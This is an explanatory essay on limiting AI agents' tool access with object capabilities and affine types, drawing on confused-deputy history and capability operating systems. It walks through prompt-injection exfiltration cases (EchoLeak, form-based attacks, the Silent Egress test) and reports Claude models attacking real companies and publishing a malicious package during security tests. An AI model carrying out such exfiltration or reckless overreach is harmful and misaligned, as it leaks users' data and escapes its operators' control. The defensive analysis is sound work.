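# Linear types and object capabilities for limiting what AI agents can do with tools

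## Agents, tools and two ways of limiting them

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that can act on its output, for example by sending an email, changing a file or paying a supplier. The functions that carry out these actions are the agent's tools. Most tools use a credential, such as a password or an access token, and that credential usually permits far more than the job requires. An agent that files emailed receipts may well use a login that could delete the whole mailbox.

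Two older ideas bear on this problem. Operating-system designers developed a way to build programs that can act only through references they have been given, called capabilities. Programming-language researchers developed linear and affine types, which mark values so that a compiler can count their uses and reject a program that uses one twice. The main appeal of both ideas is that they don't require the model to behave well. How far they can limit an agent depends on where its power to act lies.

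Suppose a small company runs an accounts agent without anyone watching every step. The agent reads invoices that arrive in a mailbox and may pay suppliers on an approved list, up to $500 in total. When invoices pile up, it may hand part of the work to two helper agents, each another model with its own tools.

### How a tool call works

The model in the accounts agent never touches the bank. It produces text, and some of that text is a request to run a named function with given arguments: a tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation from the developer of the Claude models, sets out the cycle. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a description of the arguments it takes. The model's reply contains either an answer or one or more tool calls. The application runs the functions, adds the results to the conversation and sends everything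 back, and the cycle repeats until a reply arrives with no call in it. A call to pay an invoice might look like this:

```
{"name": "pay_supplier",
 "arguments": {"supplier": "Acme Paper", "amount": 120}}
```

*Code Mode*, an article by Varda and Pai from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, explains how software tells such a request from ordinary prose. The model learns in training to output special tokens, units with no textual equivalent, before and after the request. When the closing token appears, the software pauses the model, parses the request and passes it on for execution. The result comes back to the model between another pair of special tokens.

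The harness is the ordinary program around the model that holds the credentials, runs tool calls and returns results. The payment request above contains no credentials. The harness adds them after the model has finished writing, so to the bank, the harness is making the payment. The credential is often a bearer token, a string of bits that grants access to whoever presents it.

This division is useful, because a rule in the harness holds whatever the model writes. It breaks down if the credentials sit within the model's reach. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that ran model-written code in the same container as the access tokens, so that an attacker only had to get the model to read its own surroundings. With the tokens in hand, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic's fix was to move tokens for outside tools into a vault behind a proxy,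 which looks up the right credential and makes the call itself. (Anthropic keeps the word "harness" for the loop that calls the model; in the wider sense the proxy and the vault belong to it too.)

### The Model Context Protocol

Connecting an agent to a tool used to mean writing a connector for each pair. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024, gives harnesses one way to find and use any tool. Whoever offers the tools runs an MCP server, and the harness connects to it as a client. The client mainly uses two requests. `tools/list` returns each tool's name, a description for the model to read and a schema for its arguments. `tools/call` sends one tool's name and the arguments for one call. In July 2026 the protocol's maintainers released a version in which each request is independent, with no session linking it to earlier ones. They report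 nearly half a billion downloads of the main software kits a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

A schema can place some limits on a tool call. The schema for `pay_supplier`, for example, can require the amount to be a number no larger than 500. But it doesn't account for earlier calls, so five payments of $500 would each pass.

Human approval is the other obvious check, but the specification only recommends it, so a harness can approve every call automatically and still comply. Semgrep, a code-security company, made the same point about a related MCP feature in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026). When a harness does ask the user each time, the requests tire people out and in practice users tend to ignore them, as Odersky, Zhao and colleagues observe in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026).

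### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection is text, in content the agent reads, that steers the model towards an attacker's goal. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model in a recruiter's screening tool to approve it for interview. Anyone who can email the accounts agent an invoice can try the same thing.

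Databases had a weakness that looks similar, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form and the database runs them. Engineers fixed it by keeping commands and data apart, so the database can never treat the contents of a form as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. The special tokens around a tool result mark where the text came from but do not stop it from influencing what the model writes next.

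He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. The first known example was a 1970s compiler that overwrote billing records when a user named them as its output file. He advises planning for the worst case, in which the attacker operates the agent's tools directly, and putting more effort into hard limits on what those tools can do than into keeping malicious text out.

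### Single calls and whole programs

Many agents now write short programs that call tools, instead of issuing each call separately as earlier agents did, to reduce token use. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent copying a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a sales database. With separate calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, once as a result and once as an argument, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. A program can copy the transcript without passing it through the model. The agent can also look up only the tool definitions it needs, and in Anthropic's example that change alone cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000.

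The change makes the agent harder to limit in some ways and easier in others. The harness can stop at each single call, but a program can contain a loop that calls `pay_supplier` a hundred times before the model produces another word. A program also needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the code away from everything else on the machine. In the sandbox that Varda and Pai describe, the code has no internet access. It receives objects that stand for the MCP servers, and every call on those objects goes to a supervising program that holds the access tokens. The code never receives the tokens, so it cannot leak them, but it can still call any function the objects offer, any number of times.

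A compiler can check a whole program before any of it runs. Odersky and colleagues rely on this by having their agent submit code in the language Scala, which runs only if it passes the compiler's checks. If an agent instead makes tool calls one at a time, the compiler can't check the whole series in advance, because each call arrives after the previous one has taken effect. Types can then constrain the harness's own code but not the model's plan.

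### Authority and capabilities

A program's authority is the range of effects it can cause, directly or through others. If the accounts agent cannot log in to the bank but can email a clerk who makes any payment it requests, it still has the authority to pay.

Ambient authority is authority that a program has because of who runs it, and can use without presenting any specific permission. On an ordinary computer a word processor has plenty of it: it can delete any file its user could delete. Agents acquire ambient authority by accumulation. Semgrep describes a client connected to four MCP servers, one each for files, a database, email and a shell (a program that runs operating-system commands), and writes its authority as a union of sets:

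authority = files ∪ database ∪ email ∪ shell

Text hidden in an email can then trigger a shell command, because nothing ties a tool call to the source that prompted it. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), lets a server show each caller only the tools its credentials cover. That can reduce the number of tools each server offers, but the agent still holds the tools from all the servers at once.

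The standard remedy is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder stated in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An agent that summarises a report, for example, should be able to read that report but not delete it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage an error can do and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse.

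Saltzer and Schroeder also defined a capability, as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use the object it names. A capability therefore both names a resource and permits its use. An open file that one program passes to another is a capability, but the file's name sent as text is not, because the receiver still needs permission from somewhere else. Norm Hardy, who coined the term "confused deputy", summarized the idea as "don't separate designation from authority". The software blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) repeated this maxim but warned that it mainly helps people who already understand it. A capability that takes the form of an ordinary object inside a program, like the ones in Cloudflare's sandbox, is called an object capability.

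MCP keeps the two jobs apart. A shopping server might return a basket number such as `bsk_a1b2c3` for the model to repeat in later calls. For servers that authenticate their callers, the Model Context Protocol guidance is that such a handle "is a name, not a capability", and that the server should check the caller's authorisation every time. (The same specification also uses "capabilities" for the optional features of a server, and AI researchers use the word for a model's skills. Neither has anything to do with Hardy's maxim.)

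### Types that count

A capability determines what its holder can reach. By itself, it does not limit how many holders it has or how often each one uses it, and a program can copy an ordinary reference as easily as a number. Linear and affine types restrict this copying.

A type tells the compiler what a program may do with a value. Most types leave the number of uses open. A program must use a value of linear type exactly once. A database transaction suits a linear type, because the program has to finish it, by committing or cancelling, and must not finish it twice. A program may use a value of affine type at most once, so it can drop the value but cannot copy it. A payment voucher suits an affine type, since a voucher that lapses does no harm:

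```
voucher = issue_voucher(120)
pay("Acme Paper", voucher)
pay("Acme Paper", voucher)   // error: voucher already used
```

With an affine voucher, the compiler rejects this program because of its last line, so not even the first payment goes through. With a linear voucher, it would also reject a program that issued the voucher and never used it. The compiler checks only the program itself, though. If the program could turn the voucher into a string of digits and email it to someone, no type would stop the recipient from copying the digits.

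### Three goals for the accounts agent

Under least privilege, the accounts agent can read the invoices and the list of approved suppliers and call the payment function, but it has no other access. It cannot read the director's correspondence in the same mailbox, add a supplier to the list or open a shell.

The agent also cannot duplicate its right to pay, a property called non-duplication. It may pass some or all of that right to a helper, but it then loses whatever it passes on.

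The last goal is bounded use. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are all the payments that the agent and its helpers make, in any order or at the same moment, then

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≤ $500.

An agent that meets all three goals can still make a bad payment, such as paying a fake $90 invoice sent in the name of an approved supplier.

Meeting one of these goals does not guarantee the others. Suppose an agent has one narrow permission, to pay approved suppliers up to $500. If it gives each helper a copy with its own limit, the three of them can spend $1,500. If nobody can copy the permission but it covers the company's entire bank account, a single hijacked agent can empty the account. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a vault where anyone with a copy of the combination can take any of the diamonds, which makes access both too broad and too easy to copy. They also describe passwords that work only once. An eavesdropper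 can copy such a password, but it works only for whoever uses it first.

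## The confused deputy, from a compiler to AI agents

Around 1977, a user of the computers at Tymshare, a company that rented out computing time, wiped out the company's billing records by running a compiler. Norm Hardy had heard of capabilities and thought them tidy, but he was not convinced that anyone needed them until this accident, as he explained in *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

### Hardy's compiler

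The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Hardy's team later wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler record them in (SYSX)STAT, a file in its own directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open for writing. The operating system opened the file because the compiler's licence covered everything in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the records.

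The user never had permission to change that file. The compiler used the authority of its own licence to open a file the user had named, and nothing in the request to open it showed that the name and the authority came from different parties.

Hardy considered several repairs and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any file in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL, but someone would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the compiler received its licence.

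His team added a system call that let a program state which of its two authorities it meant to use. This would have stopped the overwrite. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protecting. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

### Passing the file instead of its name

In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the user passes the compiler another capability for the debugging output. The compiler then never has to use its own authority to access a file that someone else named.

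Someone still has to turn a file name into a capability, and the safety of the arrangement depends on whose authority applies at that moment. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, shows how this works on Unix. A launcher program with little authority of its own opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file. If the user asks for the billing file, the launcher cannot open it:

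```
// passing a name
compile(source, "(SYSX)BILL")   // compiler opens it with its own licence: allowed

// passing a capability
out = open("(SYSX)BILL")        // launcher opens it for the user: refused
compile(source, out)            // never reached
```

### The same parts in an agent

The accounts agent has a counterpart for each part of Hardy's story.

| Part | Tymshare | Accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
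| Deputy | The compiler | The model and its harness |
| Deputy's authority | Licence to write in SYSX | Mailbox login and payment credential |
| Party without that authority | A user of the compiler | Anyone who can email an invoice |
| What that party supplies | A file name | Text in the invoice |
| Possible harm | Lost billing records | A bad payment or a leaked email |

At Tymshare, the person who ran the compiler also supplied the harmful file name, whereas an AI agent's attacker is usually an outsider and the person who runs the agent is the victim.

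### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their company's data. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) described how his team at the security research group Aim Labs could steal that data by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to open it or click on anything. The flaw is tracked as CVE-2025-32711.

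Copilot had access to the employee's mailbox, stored files, Teams chats and internal company sites. The attackers sent a long email divided into many sections, with headings such as a guide to onboarding or to leave of absence, so that Copilot's search was likely to retrieve it when the employee asked about one of those subjects. Each section repeated the same instructions to put the most sensitive information in the conversation into a web address. The email addressed these instructions to a human reader and never mentioned AI, which was enough to get it past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts.

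Copilot could not send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack. The data instead leaked through an image in Copilot's reply. The image's web address contained the secret, and the employee's browser fetched the image automatically. Microsoft had two defences. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of those domains hosted a Teams service that would fetch any address on request, and the attackers sent the secret through that service. Anything in Copilot's context could leak this way, including the chat history and any retrieved documents.

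The Teams service was a second confused deputy, and it resembles Hardy's compiler more closely than the model does. It accepted an address from one party and fetched it from a trusted position that the party lacked. No language model took part in that step, so passing capabilities instead of addresses could have fixed the flaw in the way Hardy proposed.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, before Aim Labs published the details, and reported no known attacks on customers.

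The fix closed particular routes but left the underlying weakness in place. In June 2026, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another attack on Copilot, which could steal emails and login codes after a single click. In December, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) reported three more that needed no click. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reported that data escaped through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outbound traffic from Copilot's sandbox, but the block failed. Microsoft had patched all three flaws by 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real-world attacks.

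### Forms and web pages

If an agent reads a public form, an attacker can reach it without knowing anyone's email address. In April 2026 the security company Capsule Security disclosed such flaws in two platforms for building business agents, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. The attacker typed instructions into a form, such as one for sales enquiries, and the agent, which had access to company data, sent data to the attacker's server, as CSO Online reported in *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). The public record of the Microsoft flaw, Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), rates it 7.5 and lists no login or user action as necessary. Both companies patched the flaws, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026).

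These disclosures show that an attack can work but not how often it does. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured the success rate in a controlled test at eBay. They built an agent on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, gave it a tool for making web requests, and placed a secret such as an access key in its context. The user asked only for a summary of a web page. The page contained an instruction, presented as a routine connectivity check, to send a request to the attacker's address with the secret attached.

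The researchers put the instruction in four different parts of the page, served the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the secret either whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. It did so in 238 of the 240 runs where the instruction asked for the whole secret, and in 185 of the 240 where it asked for pieces. The agent never contacted the server in 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary the user saw looked normal.

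The team then tested defences on the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to contact the attacker | Runs in which a request got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web content | 20 | 20 |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Both of these | 17 | 17 |
| List of approved domains, enforced by the tool | 30 | 0 |

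With the list of approved domains in place, the attack fooled the model every time, but no data leaked. This supports David C's advice to put hard limits on tools first.

The 88% figure is weak evidence about current frontier models, because Lan and colleagues deliberately made the attack easy by using one small model, a minimal system prompt and a secret in plain view. The result for the list of approved domains depends much less on the model, but it does depend on which domains are listed. Lan and colleagues chose an attacker's domain that was plainly not on their list, whereas the EchoLeak team found a service on Microsoft's list that forwarded their request. A different filter in Lan and colleagues' test also blocked every attack, but one of the words it looked for, "collect", appeared in the attacker's web addresses.

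An attacker can also avoid web requests. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports on weaknesses that let attackers extract customer records through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. Lan and colleagues did not test that route.

### A deputy that reads prose

Hardy's compiler had one piece of code that wrote statistics and another that wrote debugging output. Its programmers knew which authority each piece should use but had no way to express it, and capabilities provided one.

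A model has no such fixed places in its code, and any text it reads can affect which authority it uses. Lan and colleagues say that in the traditional problem it is unclear which party the deputy is serving, while with an agent it is unclear what the user intended.

Suppose the accounts agent holds just two payment capabilities, one for Acme Paper and one for Borough Print. Both are approved suppliers, and the company owes Acme $120. Borough sends an email claiming that it now handles Acme's billing, and the agent pays Borough. Each capability names one supplier and permits payment to it, as Hardy recommended, but the agent is entitled to use either and uses the wrong one.

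An ordinary program can make this mistake too. A careless programmer could have swapped the compiler's two capabilities, so that the statistics went into the user's file, but someone can find that bug and fix it once. A model chooses which capability to use each time it runs, and an attacker can try to influence every one of those choices.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gave the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks. They also related it to information-flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input cannot influence trusted results. The payment to Borough violates integrity because an outsider's text determined who got the money. Capabilities narrowed the choice to two suppliers but did not stop the email from influencing it.

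### How a model can use a capability

Because the model produces only text, the harness has to hold the capabilities and work out which one the text refers to. If the harness accepts any file path or account number that the model writes, Hardy's problem returns, because the harness may be using its own authority on a name that an attacker supplied through the model.

File descriptors suggest a way around this. The number 3 is only a number, and anyone can write it down. But when a Unix program asks to write to file 3, the operating system looks the number up in a table that belongs to that program, so a program cannot reach a new file by guessing. A harness could keep a similar table for each task:

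```
1   read   invoice 4411
2   pay    Acme Paper, up to $120
```

The model would write "2" to pay Acme. An attacker might get it to write "7" or another bank account number, but neither is in the table, so nothing would happen. The attacker might also get it to write "2" when no payment is due, and the table would not prevent that.

### What capabilities remove and what they leave

Capabilities prevent an attacker from gaining access to something just by naming it. If the agent holds no capability for the payroll file, even a persuasive email can't make it open that file. An attacker can make the agent do only what its capabilities already allow.

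Within that limit, the attacker can still influence which capability the model uses and how. An agent that reads the mailbox and replies to suppliers needs both abilities for its job. If a supplier's email persuades it to paste a private message into the reply, the agent has used each ability as intended, but combining them has leaked the message to the supplier.

EchoLeak shows how hard it can be to set a tight limit. Copilot is useful because it can search everything an employee can read, so restricting it to a few documents would remove much of its value. The alternative is to restrict what data can leave. But a list of Copilot's tools would not have revealed the danger, because the data left when a browser loaded an image. Capabilities limit only the effects that a program needs a capability to cause, so the designers must first recognise that displaying an image can send data.

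They must also remove the agent's other means of access. Hardy warned that systems that added capabilities to their existing mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. A carefully chosen table of permissions gives little protection if the agent can also open a shell with its user's login.

### Too much authority and no attacker

An agent with too much authority can do serious damage even when nobody is trying to trick it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Each test set up a fictional scenario in which the model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online. Anthropic had earlier attributed this to a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests. The instructions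 did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because the name matched and the test network could reach it. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

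The case of the mistaken company resembles Hardy's because a name led to the wrong target, but no outsider had supplied the name to misuse the model's access. Copilot would have leaked nothing without the attacker's email, whereas Anthropic's incidents involved no attacker's text, so a filter for injected instructions would have found nothing. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly.

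Giving the models less authority would have helped regardless of what they believed. Anthropic thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. With object capabilities, the testers could have given each model only a connection to its target machine.

The testers would still have had to set this up correctly, and Anthropic already believed that its models were isolated. But if a program starts with no access and receives each connection separately, a forgotten step is more likely to leave it unable to do its job. On a network that is open until someone closes it, one oversight can expose the whole internet.

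## How capability operating systems confine programs

The idea of an operating system in which every program starts with no access predates Hardy's accident at Tymshare. According to Levy's *Early Capability Architectures*, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966 as part of such a design. Their system was hypothetical, but later designers built on its main parts.

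### A list that programs cannot edit

In Dennis and Van Horn's design, each computation has a list of capabilities. An entry points to an object, such as a block of memory, a device or another program, and records what the computation may do with it. An entry for a block of memory might permit reading it, writing to it, running it as code, or some combination of these. The program refers to an entry only by its number, as Unix programs do with file descriptors, and the operating system checks each request against the entry.

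If a program gives a number that isn't on its list, the system suspends it and alerts the program that set up the list. An attacker would have to change the list to forge a capability, but only the kernel, the part of the operating system with full control of the machine, can do that.

A program can start another program with a new capability list and copy chosen entries from its own list into it, with the same rights or fewer, so it cannot grant a right it lacks. For example, a program that can read, write and run a block of code can give the new program only the right to run that code.

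One kind of entry lets its holder call another program, but only at starting points that the other program's owner chose. The called program then runs with its own list. A ledger program can therefore let hundreds of callers record payments without letting any of them write to its memory.

### What later systems added

Hydra, built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, let programmers define new types of object with their own operations and rights. *HYDRA Cmmp An Experimental Computer System* (1981) gives the example of a box with operations to deposit and withdraw. A right to deposit is much closer to what a task needs than a right to write to memory.

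KeyKOS came from Tymshare, where Hardy worked, and ran customers' applications from January 1983. Its programs get authority only from capabilities, which KeyKOS calls keys. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, describes this as "total reliance on capabilities without any other mechanisms". Programs communicate by sending messages through keys, and a program without a key to another program cannot contact it. The kernel stores keys apart from ordinary data, so no program can read or write the bits of a key.

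EROS, which Jonathan Shapiro and colleagues built in the 1990s, brought this design to PC processors. Shapiro and a co-author also proved that a mathematical model of EROS could confine programs, but they did not prove that the code matched the model. Researchers in Australia largely closed that gap for the seL4 kernel in 2009 with a computer-checked proof that its C code does what its specification requires, assuming that the hardware and a few low-level parts work correctly.

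Capsicum (2010) made capabilities available to existing Unix programs. A program first opens the files and connections it needs, then makes a system call that permanently blocks it from accessing anything by global name. It can then use only the file descriptors it holds or receives, and each descriptor can carry a narrower set of rights than Unix normally allows. A programmer can convert one risky program this way without changing the rest of the system.

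CHERI, from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, builds capabilities into the processor. An ordinary pointer is a number that gives a location in memory. A CHERI pointer also carries the bounds of the memory it may access, a set of permissions and a hidden tag that marks it as genuine. If a program overwrites part of the pointer with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and the pointer can no longer be used to access memory. CHERI can therefore separate two pieces of code inside the same process, such as a harness and the library it uses to read PDF invoices.

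Google's Fuchsia brought capabilities to consumer products, starting with a smart display in 2021. Its programs hold numbered handles to kernel objects, and each handle carries a set of rights, which can include the right to duplicate the handle.

### Checking for a way out

Suppose the company with the accounts agent wants to run another firm's invoice reader, but doesn't want that firm to see the invoices. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run such a program and be sure it leaked nothing to its owner.

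Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a program to leak data. The program could keep the data until its owner next used the program, write it to a file, send it in a message or encode it in the bill for its services. It could open and close a file in a pattern, which its owner's program could read by repeatedly testing whether the file was in use. It could also vary how hard it worked the machine, so that another program could read the pattern from changes in its own speed. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, one "not intended for information transfer at all".

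Forbidding the program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but he thought this impractical because it would rule out even requests to the operating system. His more workable rule was that if a confined program calls a program the customer doesn't trust, that program must be confined too.

KeyKOS turned this rule into a check that a customer can make before handing over any data. The check relies on a trusted program called a factory, which Hardy patented in *Computer security system* (1986). The invoice firm puts its program and the keys the program needs into a factory, then seals the factory and keeps only a key for requesting copies of the program. The customer can check whether the factory contains any key through which data could escape, and can refuse to use the factory or accept particular exceptions. If the customer goes ahead, the factory builds a fresh copy of the program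 using storage and processor time that the customer supplies.

A program with a read-only key to a folder could still leak its secrets by fetching a key with full rights to something inside and writing them there. KeyKOS therefore has a "sense key", which weakens every key fetched through it. *KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy 1985) explains that the holder of a sense key can browse a whole structure but cannot change any part of it. The factory's check accepts sense keys but treats most stronger keys as possible leaks.

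This check depends only on which capabilities the program holds, not on its code, so it works equally well for a program whose behaviour nobody can predict, such as a language model. The result also stays valid as the program runs, because a program can pass a capability to another program only if it already holds a capability to reach it. If a group of programs starts with no path to the outside, no messages among them can create one.

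The accounts agent can't pass such a strict test because it has to make payments. Someone must examine each exception, and EchoLeak showed how easily a designer can miss one. A payment can also leak information, as Lampson pointed out about the bill. If a hijacked agent can choose any amount from one cent to $120, it has 12,000 choices, so a single payment can carry log₂ 12,000 ≈ 13.6 bits to the supplier. Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine what goes into such a channel. The harness could apply this by taking the amount from an approved invoice instead of letting the model choose it.

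Covert channels are harder to close. Lampson suggested slowing the program down or adding false disk activity to hide the pattern. He accepted that a customer might settle for a limit on how fast data could leak.

### Limits on storage and processor time

Confinement doesn't stop a program from using up all of a machine's resources. KeyKOS allocated storage through programs called space banks. In Bomberger and colleagues' example, a department that has bought a megabyte gets a key to a bank holding 256 pages of 4 kilobytes each. The department can create smaller banks for its own programs, but all their pages come from the same megabyte. According to *Security in KeyKOS*, by Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, the system's official banks never hand out the same page twice.

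Meters do the same for processor time. Every running program needs a key to a meter, and every meter except the first sits below another. As a program runs, the kernel counts down its own meter and all the meters above it. When any of them reaches zero, the program stops without losing its data, and a supervising program can decide whether to add more time. Suppose a meter starts with B seconds and nobody refills it. If the programs below it use t₁, t₂, …, tₙ seconds, then

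t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ ≤ B.

The accounts agent's spending limit has the same form. With a $500 meter for the agent and a $300 meter below it for each of its two helpers, neither helper could spend more than $300, and all three together could spend no more than $500. Copying a meter key wouldn't help an attacker, because every copy leads to the same counter. The spending limit is harder to enforce, though, because KeyKOS hands out processor time itself and can stop at zero, whereas the harness doesn't control the bank that pays the suppliers.

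seL4 extends the accounting to the kernel's own memory. A program that creates thousands of threads could otherwise exhaust the kernel, which needs memory to keep track of each one. At startup, seL4 therefore gives all the free memory to the first program, as capabilities for "untyped" memory. Anyone who wants a new thread or page has to supply untyped memory for it, and the kernel refuses to use the same bytes for two objects at once. If a program has received one megabyte, everything the kernel creates at its request must fit in that megabyte.

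A later version of seL4 added scheduling contexts, which are capabilities for processor time that specify a budget and a period, such as 2 milliseconds in every 10. A thread without one cannot run. A program can lend its scheduling context to a service it calls, so that the service uses the caller's budget. The budget refills automatically, unlike a KeyKOS meter, which holds a fixed amount of time.

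### Copying a capability

Kernels prevent programs from forging capabilities, but most let programs copy them. Rajunas and colleagues wrote that KeyKOS, which calls its capabilities keys, was designed to "allow keys to be freely copied and passed" and relied on confinement to control where they went. They knew of proposals for capabilities that nobody could copy, but they thought none of the mechanisms for restricting capabilities was convenient, or convincing as a way to control their spread while letting programmers get their work done.

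In KeyKOS, one kind of key works only once. When a program calls another and waits for an answer, the kernel creates a "resume key" for the reply. The program that receives it can copy it and share the copies, but as soon as any program uses one, the kernel replaces all the others with empty keys. If two helpers held copies of a payment right that worked this way, only the first to use it would succeed.

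Fuchsia's kernel instead refuses to copy a handle that lacks the right to duplicate, and a program that sends a handle in a message loses it. A payment right in this form would have one holder at a time, but that holder could use it repeatedly and could make payments on behalf of a program that lacks the right.

A capability system can therefore limit a capability to a single use or prevent it from being copied, and can do either without the other. The kernel enforces these rules only when a program tries to break them, whereas a compiler that checks affine types can reject the program before it starts.

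### Three objections to capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) answers three common criticisms of capabilities. The first is that they are just another way of writing an access control list, which is attached to a resource and lists the users who may use it. In a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, an access control list is a column and a capability list is a row, so both seem to hold the same information.

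Miller and colleagues replied that such a table shows access at only one moment, not how it changes. An access list also needs a name for every user, which is awkward when programs start and stop quickly. In practice, systems with access lists grant rights to user accounts, so every program a person runs has the same rights. Because the permission stays with the file, a program has to refer to the file by a separate name, which led to the error in Hardy's compiler.

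The second criticism is that capability systems cannot confine programs. It goes back to Boebert's 1984 argument about a system with secret and public areas. Alice, a program in the public area, holds a capability to write there and stores a copy of it in public memory. Bob, a program in the secret area, may read public memory, so Bob reads the capability and uses it to write secrets where anyone can see them.

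Boebert's argument works only if a program can store a capability as ordinary data. KeyKOS, EROS and nearly all other capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so Bob could read Alice's data but not receive her capability. Miller and colleagues accepted that Boebert was right about systems that can't distinguish the two. Bearer tokens have this weakness because they are ordinary data.

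The third criticism is that nobody can take a capability back. Miller and colleagues answered that the owner can give others a capability to a go-between program and later tell that program to stop passing on their requests. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* argued that earlier analyses had missed such solutions because they considered only changes to the record of who may access what. KeyKOS could also cancel keys directly. When a program returns a page to its space bank, the kernel empties every slot that holds a key to that page.

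These replies settle what a capability system can do. The criticism of access lists depends more on how people build them, and Miller and colleagues were describing the systems they knew in 2003. Android has since given each app its own user account, which separates one app's rights from another's. But it doesn't distinguish two running copies of the same app, and a company would need that distinction for two helper agents doing different jobs.

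### Why access lists became the norm

Miller and colleagues say access lists appeal to administrators because administrators can list the users they know and reason about them. To find out who can read the payroll file, an administrator looks at the file's list. In a capability system, the administrator would have to search every program for a capability to that file, and for capabilities to other programs that could read it on request. Rajunas and colleagues noted that US Department of Defense rules required records of who could access which data.

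Existing software was another obstacle, because Unix programs expect to open files by name and few customers would rewrite them for a new kind of operating system. KeyKOS could run Unix on top of its own kernel, but programs running in that Unix still expected the usual Unix permissions. According to Miller and colleagues, the belief that capabilities could not confine programs or be revoked also did harm. They found researchers citing it as a reason to avoid capabilities.

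Some early capability machines were slow, but slowness probably doesn't explain what happened to KeyKOS. Its developers reported that sending a message between programs took as few as 90 instructions on an IBM mainframe.

The case for access lists is weaker for agents, because an administrator may know every employee by name but not every helper that an agent starts for a few minutes. The company still needs to be able to find out who can spend its money, so a capability system for agents would have to record who has that authority.

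### Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents. It describes a library that runs inside an ordinary Python program and treats each agent as a process with its own capabilities. The library is meant for agents that change as they work, by writing new tools, starting helpers or saving copies of themselves. Its main rule is that these changes may alter what an agent can request but not what it is allowed to do. For example, an agent without permission to delete files still can't delete them after writing a tool for that purpose.

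Before carrying out an operation, the runtime requires all of these conditions to hold:

allowed = process is live ∧ capability covers it ∧ task permits it ∧ policy or a person approves it ∧ budget remains ∧ operation is of a known type

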